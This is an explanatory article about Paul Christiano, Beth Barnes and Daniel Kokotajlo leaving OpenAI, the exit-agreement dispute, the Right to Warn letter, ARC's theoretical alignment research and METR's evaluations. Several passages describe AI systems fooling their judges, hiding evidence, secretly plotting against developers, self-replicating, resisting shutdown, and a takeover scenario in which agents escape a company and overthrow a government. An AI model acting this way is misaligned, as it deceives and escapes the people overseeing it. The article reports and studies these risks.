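# Former OpenAI researchers who founded AI safety nonprofits: ARC, METR and the AI Futures Project

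## How and why each founder left OpenAI

Paul Christiano, Beth Barnes and Daniel Kokotajlo worked as AI researchers at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, before starting nonprofits concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Christiano left in January 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of how to make AI systems do what people intend. He describes himself as ARC's executive director in *Paul Christiano*, a profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Barnes left in 2022 and co-founded METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which measures what AI systems can do and investigates AI companies. Kokotajlo left in April 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which he directs and which publishes forecasts and policy plans.

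### Basic concepts

Alignment means making an AI system try to do what its developers or users intend. This is separate from how capable the system is, and people in this field worry about systems that are very capable but badly aligned.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common alignment technique that trains a model to produce outputs people rate highly. Usually, people compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the first model is trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, credits Christiano with foundational work on the method. RLHF depends on raters who can tell good work from bad, so it becomes less reliable as the work goes beyond what they understand.

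Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at almost every cognitive task. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems they have built. Automated AI research means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce the next AI systems, and an intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability as that research builds on its own results. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, Kokotajlo said he expects companies to automate AI research first and the faster research to then produce superintelligence, while most people outside the companies are still doing their jobs much as before. Anyone who finds this sequence plausible will care a great deal about whether somebody solves alignment before it starts.

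### Christiano, January 2021

Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017 and later ran its language model alignment team. He left at the end of January 2021 and announced the new nonprofit, ARC, on 27 April in *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021). ARC was then one person doing theoretical research, with plans for a small team.

Three days later Christiano opened an online question-and-answer thread, and somebody asked why several people had left OpenAI at about the same time. He answered in *AMA* that he had left mainly to work on "more conceptual/theoretical issues" in alignment. He had long expected to return to that kind of work and thought OpenAI was not the best place for it. He added that he would probably have left sooner if he had not ended up managing the alignment team after a colleague, Geoffrey Irving, left.

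Christiano also had some secondary reasons, and his timing was partly related to other departures. At the end of 2020 OpenAI had announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving, and Amodei and several colleagues went on to found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals. Many of the people Christiano used to talk with had gone, so he valued staying less and outside conversations more. The exits had also shaken up the company's safety work, and he thought it was a good time for his own team to change managers, though he allowed that this might have been a rationalisation. He declined to speak for anyone else who left.

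In the same thread, Christiano defended the practical alignment work he had helped to start at OpenAI, which continued under Jan Leike. He thought that even if alignment was not extremely hard, there was a reasonable chance it would fail because people did a poor job under time pressure, and that teams with practice on real models were the best protection against this. If alignment needed big new ideas, he thought somebody inside the companies would still have to test and adopt them. Asked whether people interested in alignment should still apply to OpenAI, he said it still seemed a good place to go, though he was less in the loop than a few months earlier.

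### Barnes, 2022

Barnes worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind on evaluating new models and on debate, a proposed safety technique in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a human judge. She left OpenAI in 2022 to run a project inside ARC on evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do. The project later became METR.

Barnes's aims are easier to establish than her reasons for leaving. In the 2024 AXRP podcast episode *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, she described METR's mission as to "have the world not be taken by surprise by dangerous AI stuff happening". That is a reason to want independent measurement, and it is consistent with leaving a developer to do that work elsewhere, but it doesn't imply any particular quarrel with OpenAI. Barnes wrote a comment about her exit papers two years after she signed them, discussed below, but it gives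 no reason for her departure.

### Kokotajlo, April 2024

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned in April 2024. In a public statement on 4 June, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, he wrote that he had resigned after "losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly" as it tried to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant AI systems generally smarter than humans. He wrote that he had joined hoping OpenAI would invest much more in safety research as its systems grew more capable, but it never did. He told the New York Times that in 2023 he had urged Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to "pivot to safety", and that Altman claimed to agree but little changed.

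One episode from the same period gives the complaint some support. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to Superalignment, a new team set up to find a successor to RLHF for systems whose work people cannot judge. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the team whom OpenAI fired, says the company broke the promise, and journalists reported the same. In *OpenAI Fallout* (2024), Mowshowitz rejects the defence that most of the computing power could have come late in the plan. Aschenbrenner has an obvious grievance, but OpenAI had still not responded to his account more than a week after he gave it.

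Kokotajlo resigned because he had lost confidence in OpenAI. The company then asked him to sign exit papers that would have stopped him from criticising it, and he refused because he wanted to speak freely. Retellings often merge these two decisions.

### What the exit papers required

OpenAI, like many startups, paid its staff partly in equity, which vests, or becomes the employee's own, over time. People in the industry generally treat vested equity as pay already earned. Because OpenAI was a private company, its staff could sell their equity only in tender offers, which were occasional sale rounds organised by the company.

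People who left OpenAI received a general release containing a non-disparagement agreement with no end date, which forbade them to criticise the company, and a clause forbidding them to reveal that the agreement existed. The covering letter told them to sign within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested equity, though some people got only seven days. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fallout*, using documents obtained by the journalist Kelsey Piper, that when employees objected to losing their equity, OpenAI instead threatened to exclude those who did not sign from future tender offers. They would keep their shares but have no practical way to sell them.

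Kokotajlo understood from the paperwork and from what OpenAI told him that refusing to sign would cost him his vested equity after 60 days. He told the company that he could not sign because he did not think the policy was ethical. OpenAI accepted this and they parted ways. In an online comment soon afterwards, he estimated that the equity had been worth about 85% of his family's net worth, counting the equity itself. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining, so he could not speak freely about everything.

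### From the Vox report to the release of former staff

On 17 May 2024, three days after Leike and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever left the company, Piper published the terms in Vox. She wrote that the agreement barred former employees from ever criticising OpenAI, or even acknowledging that the agreement existed.

Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never used the provision and that he had not known about it, Getahun reported for Business Insider. Altman apologised and said the company was already correcting its exit papers.

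On 22 May Piper published a second report, this time with documents. They included incorporation papers from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave the company holding employees' equity the power to cancel vested equity. Gizmodo concluded that the leak suggested Altman did know. His signature shows that he approved the terms, but not that he had read them or knew how his staff were using them. Other executives had signed the exit letters and the agreements, one of them as late as 29 April 2024. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019 and said that his team had caught it only about a month before.

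The question came up again in 2025, when twelve former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), one of them, Todor Markov, told the court that Altman had "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge" of the company's practices. Markov was by then working at Anthropic, a competitor. What Altman personally knew remains in dispute, but senior people at OpenAI had their names on the paperwork, so it is very hard to believe that none of them knew.

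A specialist who draws up employment agreements partly defended OpenAI, telling Mowshowitz that much of this was standard practice and that people who sign such agreements without a lawyer have themselves to blame. But the specialist thought the seven-day deadline was seriously wrong and that it was unfair to turn a release of legal claims into a lifelong ban on criticism.

OpenAI backed down within the week, saying it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard paperwork and release former employees from existing ones, except where the obligation was mutual. In a memo to former staff, it added that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not the person had signed. In *OpenAI Fallout*, Mowshowitz pointed out that a statement that the company does not intend to enforce a contract is weaker than a new contract, and that the memo did not limit OpenAI's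 control over tender offers.

### What OpenAI threatened and what it enforced

OpenAI made the threat in writing but says it never carried it out. Piper, who had seen hundreds of pages of the company's documents, treated that claim as technically true. Even unenforced, the threat could pressure people to sign. Jacob Hilton, who had left about a year earlier, wrote that he signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity", The Decoder reported.

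Kokotajlo did not lose the money. Accounts differ mostly because they describe different moments. When he made his 85% estimate, he believed the equity was gone and wrote of it as something he had given up. OpenAI's memo then covered people who had refused to sign, and before the end of May he confirmed that he still had his vested equity. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo*, a profile from September 2024, says that the clause "would have cost him approximately $2 million", and 80,000 Hours accurately says that he risked giving up millions. Keeping the equity does not diminish his decision, since he had no reason in April to expect the company to reverse itself.

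Mowshowitz also wrote that everyone before Kokotajlo had signed, which is too strong. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, listed former employees who might still be under the agreement, but three were later removed after reporting that they had never signed. One of the three had left in 2018, before the provision existed.

Barnes appears on the same list. It included at least 12 people working in AI policy and 6 in safety evaluations, which raised the concern that an evaluator who has secretly promised never to criticise a company is poorly placed to judge it. One former employee, who had been under such an agreement until recently, doubted that it made much difference, because evaluators already have professional reasons to avoid attacking companies in public. Others answered that outsiders cannot tell whether someone is silent because they are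 content or because an agreement prevents them from speaking.

Barnes replied in the comments that she had signed the release. At the time, she had assumed that OpenAI could not mean to sue anyone over true and reasonable criticism, and it had not occurred to her that the company might take back her equity. OpenAI had since told her by email that it would release her, though she noted that the original contract allowed changes only in a document signed by both sides. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* therefore lists her as recently released.

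She thought signing had probably had some effect, because she wanted AI companies to see her as someone who keeps her agreements and can be trusted with confidential information. But in her experience, other pressures did more to keep researchers quiet. Confidentiality agreements rule out any criticism based on what a person saw inside a company. Companies can also punish critics informally, for instance by cooperating less with them or making life harder for their colleagues. If she is right, the release of former staff in May 2024 removed only one of the smaller obstacles to criticism.

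### The Right to Warn letter

Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former AI company employees addressed those larger obstacles in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, on 4 June 2024. Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI staff. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

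The signers argued that AI companies know much about the risks of their systems that the public does not, have only weak obligations to share it, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments can oversee these companies properly, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Ordinary whistleblower law does not help much because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the signers was legal.

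They asked companies for four commitments:

- no contracts that forbid risk-related criticism, and no retaliation through vested equity
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent body
- a culture in which staff can voice such concerns openly, so long as they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

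The fourth request drew the most criticism. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected that it would let safety staff disclose secrets at their own discretion, and that leaks from a leading AI company can themselves be dangerous. He also predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if they thought those researchers might go public later. The signers' demand was narrower than his summary suggests, because they accepted that employees should first use an anonymous internal process wherever an adequate one exists. But under the letter, the employee would often be the one to decide whether a process was adequate and whether it had failed, so much of Achiam's objection still applies. Mowshowitz, who sympathised with the signers, thought that the first three requests should be uncontroversial and that the fourth was "asking a lot".

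Another complaint was that the whistleblowers had little to report. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo's one specific allegation in the New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer also suggested that the signers' contracts may have kept them from saying more. That may be so, but outsiders cannot tell whether a signer has been silenced or has little to report. The case for the letter is better if it does not depend on hidden scandals. Neel Nanda, a signer who worked at Google DeepMind, said that he had nothing in particular to warn about but thought that companies building something this consequential should guarantee the right to warn. OpenAI said that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that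 rigorous debate was crucial.

### One protest among three departures

Kokotajlo wrote in his June statement that people began resigning once they realised OpenAI would not make the turn towards safety, and that he was neither the first nor the last. He did not name Christiano or Barnes, and neither is among the seven people who signed the letter under their own names.

The equity provision dated from 2019, so a friendly account of leaving written in 2021 is weaker evidence than it looks. Christiano's is still credible, mainly because he volunteered that his colleagues' exits had influenced him and recommended OpenAI to job seekers when he could have said nothing. In 2026 he returned as a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

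Barnes's views are closer to Kokotajlo's. She wrote that AI companies should have no non-disparagement provisions and should protect employees who report safety concerns, even when this means disclosing confidential information. The latter is roughly the letter's most disputed request. She also liked an old proposal by Christiano that a company mark certain public statements and let its employees anonymously attach corrections to them. But she sold her OpenAI equity in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work, and she wrote that people like her hold back from criticism partly because they want to be neutral experts "rather than an advocacy group".

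## Paul Christiano and the Alignment Research Center

Christiano left OpenAI to work on theory about a weakness in training by reward. RLHF is one form of this training, and companies similarly train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can. Christiano (2026) argues in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that this could motivate agents to undermine human control, seek power and hide evidence of their actions, all in pursuit of goals that merely correlate with reward.

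A system that optimizes only for high scores will behave just like one that tries to do what its users intend, until it can score well by fooling whoever judges it. More capable systems have more chances to do that. Christiano says that this long seemed a theoretical possibility, but that recent public incidents suggest it is more than that. Training by reward does not necessarily produce such a system, since sincere helpfulness also scores well. But developers who look only at outputs may be unable to tell which kind of system they have built, so ARC looks for methods that use the network's internals and still work when people cannot judge the output.

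### Eliciting latent knowledge

In December 2021, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described ARC's first research problem in a report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The owner watches through a camera, and a part of the system called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show if the system follows a given plan. The owner approves plans whose forecast shows the diamond still in place.

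Suppose that under one plan a thief takes the diamond and sticks a picture of it in front of the camera. The forecast video looks fine, but to forecast it correctly, the predictor may have had to represent the theft and the picture somewhere in its internal calculations. Knowledge that is present in the network but missing from its output is called latent.

An obvious remedy is to train another component, a reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People would supply the correct answers in cases they understand. The trouble is that two quite different reporters would do well in this training:

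- An honest translator reports what the predictor represents.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and reports that.

The two give identical answers wherever people judge correctly, so the training data doesn't favor the honest translator. With the tampered camera, the honest translator reports a theft, while the human simulator reports that all is well. If the trick also fooled some of the people who wrote the training answers, the human simulator would score higher because it would reproduce their mistakes. The human simulator might also be easier to learn if the predictor represents the world so differently from us that translation is hard.

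ARC wanted a method that would work even in the worst case anyone could think of, so its researchers would propose a training strategy and then try to invent a situation in which it failed. This standard was demanding and abstract. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes the problem as one that made sense as philosophy but was hard to turn into experiments on current models. ARC's later work is easier to check because it requires numerical answers.

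### Heuristic arguments

In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Xu published *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, which deals with estimates that fall short of proof. Mathematicians often estimate a quantity by assuming that its parts are independent, then revise the estimate if they find a connection. This is the simplest reason for expecting infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two), a conjecture nobody had proved when the paper appeared. ARC calls such reasoning a heuristic argument and wants rules precise enough for a computer to apply it to a neural network.

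Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 account of the research, gives a small example. Suppose a program classes a model's output as catastrophic only when three conditions hold together, and each holds for one input in a million. If they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Finding this by testing random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ tests, while estimating the conditions separately takes about three million. But suppose researchers then discover that two of the conditions always occur together because both depend on the same internal calculation. The estimate becomes 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹², a million times higher. The accuracy of a heuristic argument therefore depends on how well researchers search for such connections.

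ARC hopes to use such estimates in training. A catastrophe detector, perhaps built from other AI models, would examine a model's outputs. One process would look for the kinds of input most likely to cause catastrophes, while another would adjust the model to make them less likely. Both need an estimate of how often the model fails. Random testing estimates this poorly when failures are rare, because a model that fails once in a billion inputs will probably pass a million tests. A model smarter than the detector might also fool it, which ARC treats as a separate problem.

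ARC also has an unusual rule that its estimators, which it calls mechanistic, can't generalize from tested inputs to untested ones without an explanation of the network's behavior. Suppose a network accepts any string of n ones and zeros, and a crude analysis of its structure predicts an average output of 0. Somebody then tries a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2ⁿ, which is close to 0 when n is large, because it would change its prediction only for those hundred inputs. It could answer 1 only if it had an explanation of why the network produces 1. This rule would be far too strict for most purposes, but it makes sense when evaluating a system that might behave well only on the inputs that people happen to test.

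### What ARC has shown and what is missing

Since 2025 ARC has organised its research around a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is roughly that for any network design there is a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as random sampling in about the same computing time, provided it gets an explanation of the particular network's structure, which can be about as long as the list of the network's parameters. If sampling runs 1/ε² inputs through the network, the estimator's squared error should be at most ε² times the variance of the output.

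An early version of the conjecture was flawed because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC now requires the estimator to do well on average over randomly chosen questions about the network. People don't need to understand the explanation, because an algorithm will read it. Most other research on the inner workings of neural networks aims for a partial understanding that people can follow.

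ARC had earlier tried estimating rare outputs more directly. Its researcher Jacob Hilton reported in a talk, *Low probability estimation*, that methods using a network's internals beat naive sampling. The team then moved to theory on simpler networks with random weights. The main result came in May 2026, when Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) proved in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that the approach can beat sampling in one setting. The task was to estimate the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network in which each layer feeds the next, over inputs drawn from a bell curve.

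Their algorithm starts with statistics that describe the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them, without running any inputs through the network. These statistics, called cumulants, include averages and covariances (how much two values vary together), and the higher ones measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking more of them gives a better estimate but takes more computation. For a network n units wide, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of about ε², while the best version of the new algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², making it faster by a factor of n.

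In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, the algorithms beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Their advantage grew as the event became rarer, the result that matters most for ARC's purpose. Wu and colleagues also used the estimates to train one small network to imitate another.

The proof covers only polynomial activation functions (the simple non-linear step inside each unit), whereas most of the experiments used a different kind. The factor-of-n gain applies only when the required error is small, and the algorithms scale less well with depth than sampling does. A more serious limit is that these networks have random weights and have learned nothing, while a model would acquire a harmful goal through training. ARC has reported only partial progress on trained networks, in a narrow case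 with one very wide hidden layer where only the second layer of weights is trained.

ARC still needs a way to detect structure as training adds it to a network and to turn that structure into advice for the estimator. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Mike Winer writes that "we don't have a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully ..." and that continued failure would be a huge red flag. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently work out more from the finished code than what it does. A trained network might be just as unreadable, so ARC plans to watch the training itself.

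Other parts are vaguer still. ARC has no precise definition of "mechanistic". It has spent little time on how to handle real data or on which behaviour to reward, and Winer expects it will be years before ARC can test techniques for deciding what to reward. The closest descendant of the diamond problem is mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag outputs that look good for the wrong reasons. Winer cannot say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can.

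In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a LessWrong discussion, one contributor also argued that an explanation could fail to show that a model is secretly plotting against its developers. An explanation has limited room, and the natural rule is to use that room for whatever affects the model's performance, but plotting may not change how the model performs in training. Someone who had since returned to ARC replied in 2026 that ARC now had much clearer answers to most such questions, though perhaps not more comforting ones.

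The 2026 proof is good evidence that sampling can be beaten, which was far from obvious, but it is very little help in judging whether ARC can predict the behaviour of a large language model. ARC has opened the work on random networks to outsiders through a contest with the competition platform AIcrowd. AI systems that prove theorems may also help, although several of the missing pieces still have to be stated precisely before anyone can prove anything about them.

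### Government and the OpenAI Foundation

In 2024, Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. He stayed on under the next administration as a senior technical adviser at the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the OpenAI Foundation, he has worked there on evaluating the most advanced models, including for capabilities that matter to national security. ARC meanwhile continued its research, and Hilton and Christiano share senior authorship of the 2026 proof.

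On 9 September 2026 the Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. He is only a non-voting observer on the board of the company itself. He keeps his post at CAISI but recuses himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal addresses an obvious conflict of interest, but it also takes him off much of the government work that qualified him for the board.

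Christiano's seat is somewhat more important because the two boards overlap. Commenters in the LessWrong discussion of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* pointed out that nine people, including Altman, sit on both, so the Foundation's directors largely oversee themselves. Only Christiano and the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, sit on the Foundation's board alone.

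In the same discussion, someone asked whether Christiano had signed OpenAI's exit agreement in 2021. He replied that he had signed the standard agreement and had not addressed this publicly before, but he disagreed with the questioner's source about its legal and practical meaning. He holds no OpenAI equity and held none when he joined the government. His long silence counts somewhat against him as a future whistleblower, though the commenter who had raised this concern found his explanation reasonable.

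### His estimates of the risk

Christiano has given numbers for the risk several times. They are easy to misread because they measure different things.

| Date | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 22% | People build AI systems that take over, with no deadline |
| April 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI, by takeover or otherwise |
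| 9 September 2026 | "4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years" | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, all things considered |
| 16 November 2026 | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year" | AI takeover |
| 16 November 2026 | "maybe a 1/3 chance" within one year | Superintelligence, if development does not slow |

Christiano's 2023 figures cover the whole transition to powerful AI, however long it takes, so a drop from 22% to 4% would not mean that he had become less worried. By September 2026 he thought the danger could be very near. OpenAI had predicted that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, and Christiano thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years. In the six months after full automation, he wrote, algorithms could improve more than they had in the nearly ten years since the appearance of the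 Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. He believed this would produce superintelligence, and that without better alignment people would permanently lose control of it and most of them could die.

He gave the November estimates in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month, and to new measurements by METR. He was clearly more worried, but the headline makes the change look bigger than his words do. In September he had already said that his numbers were not precise or stable, and in ratio terms 4% is closer to 10% than to 1%.

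He added that the risk would be "significantly more than" 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, paraphrases him as giving a 50% chance of disaster in that case. Much depends on whether automated research would speed up further research. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil puts only about a 20% chance on an intelligence explosion before 2029.

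### The case for a pause

In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) summarises the kind of takeover that Christiano described to Patel. In this scenario, a group of AI agents inside a company gains effective control of it and copies itself outside the company. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the US government. To prevent this, a company would have to notice the danger and slow down in time.

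For now, Christiano wants the leading AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is much better, a narrower proposal than a halt to all AI development. Better algorithms are useful to anyone who copies them, and he thinks they would be easy to steal. Constantin reports him saying that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their algorithmic work. He wants security fixed first because a company whose models became dangerous would have little reason to slow down if a rival government could steal its models or methods and race ahead. He thinks fixing security would take at least some months, and possibly six to twelve.

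This argument should appeal even to people who think alignment is easy, as long as they care about keeping the technology from rival governments. Its weakness is that it depends on cooperation, since a company that paused alone would fall behind competitors who carried on. Christiano admits that few people share his view. He thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, which is a big condition.

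If Christiano is right that there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, ARC's theory, which still lacks basic definitions, will probably arrive too late unless something slows AI development or AI systems do much of the remaining work. According to Patel, Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and that the hope is for AI systems to find a solution during the intelligence explosion. A pause would at least give researchers more time to find one beforehand.

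### Joining the board or leaving the companies

On 8 October 2026, a month after Christiano joined the board, Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), asking safety-minded researchers to do almost the opposite. He acknowledged that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public. But he argued that their safety work is not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the argument that the United States must get there before China, or one company before another, because he thinks none of them is ready to build AI safely. He was also recruiting for organisations like LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design, which Canada and Germany had just helped to fund with more than $200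 million.

Christiano agrees with much of this. He wrote in September that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion", and because developers can do a lot on their own, including slowing down, while governments work towards wider coordination. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour they can verify.

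Bengio's letter is addressed to researchers, who have a stronger case for leaving than a board member does. Researchers answer to the company's managers and contribute skilled work, so enough resignations might slow the company down. Members of the Safety and Security Committee don't build the systems, but they have formal authority over the people who do. The committee can demand safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release, according to a passage from OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general that a commenter quoted in the LessWrong discussion. If Christiano resigned, OpenAI would lose no engineering capacity, but the committee would lose a member prepared to call the risk unacceptable.

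Another objection concerns Christiano himself. One critic in the same discussion, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, wrote that the connection had led safety researchers to behave with less integrity, and expected Christiano to no longer speak honestly about AI companies. The critic resigned from Constellation, a workspace for AI safety researchers, partly because of Christiano's influence on its strategy. The November interview counts against the critic's prediction. Speaking as a private citizen, Christiano described OpenAI's security failures and said of the companies' work on algorithms that "they should stop that right now", but he did not say where anyone else at OpenAI stood on a pause.

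The committee's powers may also be a poor match for the danger Christiano describes. The quoted passage singles out the release of models, but he worries most about AI systems that a company uses internally to build their successors, which could become dangerous before any release. To use its wider power to demand safety measures, the committee would have to learn what was happening inside the company early enough to act. Christiano told Patel that the companies probably lack the mature risk assessment and governance they would need to notice when things start to go wrong.

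## Beth Barnes and METR

Christiano doubts that AI companies would notice in time if their own systems became dangerous. Barnes has spent her career since OpenAI working on that problem by measuring AI systems from outside the companies that build them. She thinks the public and governments need independent evidence of how dangerous these systems are, and that companies should not be the only judges of their own models.

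The case for this holds even if everyone at the companies is honest. The Right to Warn letter had already pointed to the companies' financial motives and private knowledge. Those can bias an honest company too, since it may interpret ambiguous results favorably when the alternative is to hold back its newest model. Even a very careful company would struggle to prove to outsiders that it had been careful.

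### From ARC Evals to METR

Barnes founded METR and is its chief executive. According to METR, her work at OpenAI included helping to develop safety targets and checking code-writing models for misalignment before release. She started ARC Evals inside ARC in 2022. In its first well-known work, the team tested whether early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could copy themselves to new computers, acquire resources and become hard to shut down. It concluded that the models could not.

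The tests gave the group a reputation as an auditor, which it later tried to correct. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the organisation called the tests informal pilots and wrote, "We should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude". It said its top priority was the science of evaluations and that it wanted to design tests that governments, companies or other evaluators could run. ARC announced in September 2023 that the project would become a separate nonprofit, which took the name METR that December.

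METR refuses cash from AI companies for its work. It does accept access to their models and free tokens, the units in which companies meter and sell the use of a model. METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have provided both. Its recent funding includes ten million dollars from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, according to the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

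### How the time horizon works

METR is best known for the time horizon, a measure of AI models' ability that Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with 50% success.

They first timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks, mostly in software and AI research engineering. The length of a task is normally the average time of the people who completed it. A model then attempts the same tasks, and the researchers record how often it succeeds. Success tends to fall as tasks get longer, so they fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and stays between 0 and 1, to success against the logarithm of task length:

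p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂h − log₂t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how steeply p falls as t increases. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%.

Suppose a model completes 90% of tasks that take people 15 minutes and 10% of tasks that take four hours. One hour is midway between these on a logarithmic scale, so the model's horizon is one hour. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by three, from 9 to 1 at 15 minutes to 3 to 1 at half an hour and 1 to 1 at one hour. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, which the curve reaches at about 25 minutes. The model is therefore fairly reliable only on tasks much shorter than its headline horizon.

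AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) takes as its example the statement that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This means that the model had about an even chance of completing tasks that would take a human expert nearly five hours. The model itself might finish such a task in a few minutes.

### How fast the horizon is growing

The March 2025 paper found that the horizon of the leading models had been doubling about every seven months, which is roughly 3.3-fold growth a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. A horizon of five hours would grow in a year to about 16 hours at the older rate and 50 at the newer one.

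METR had already revised its figures in January 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on that revision, estimated the growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of the companies' computing budgets. The November figure does not yet show a slowdown.

METR's estimate of the growth rate is more trustworthy than its estimate of any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exactly known. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves changed more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that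 stretches all the human times equally also stretches every model's horizon equally, so the ratios between models, and therefore the growth rate, stay the same. The trend could still be distorted if METR recruited stronger experts for the harder tasks, because those tasks would then look too short relative to the easy ones. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this.

### Longer tasks and matters of judgement

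Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Once a model completes most of them, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time lies near or beyond the longest tasks in the collection, and a handful of results determine the estimate. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* had already criticized the very wide confidence intervals and the shortage of long tasks, though it called the evaluation valuable.

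The November update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, but it only partly solves the problem. Timing experts on a task that takes weeks is slow and expensive, so METR has to estimate how long people would need for many of the new tasks, and the uncertainty on the longest ones remains wide. At a tenfold annual growth rate, any new collection of tasks will also soon become too easy.

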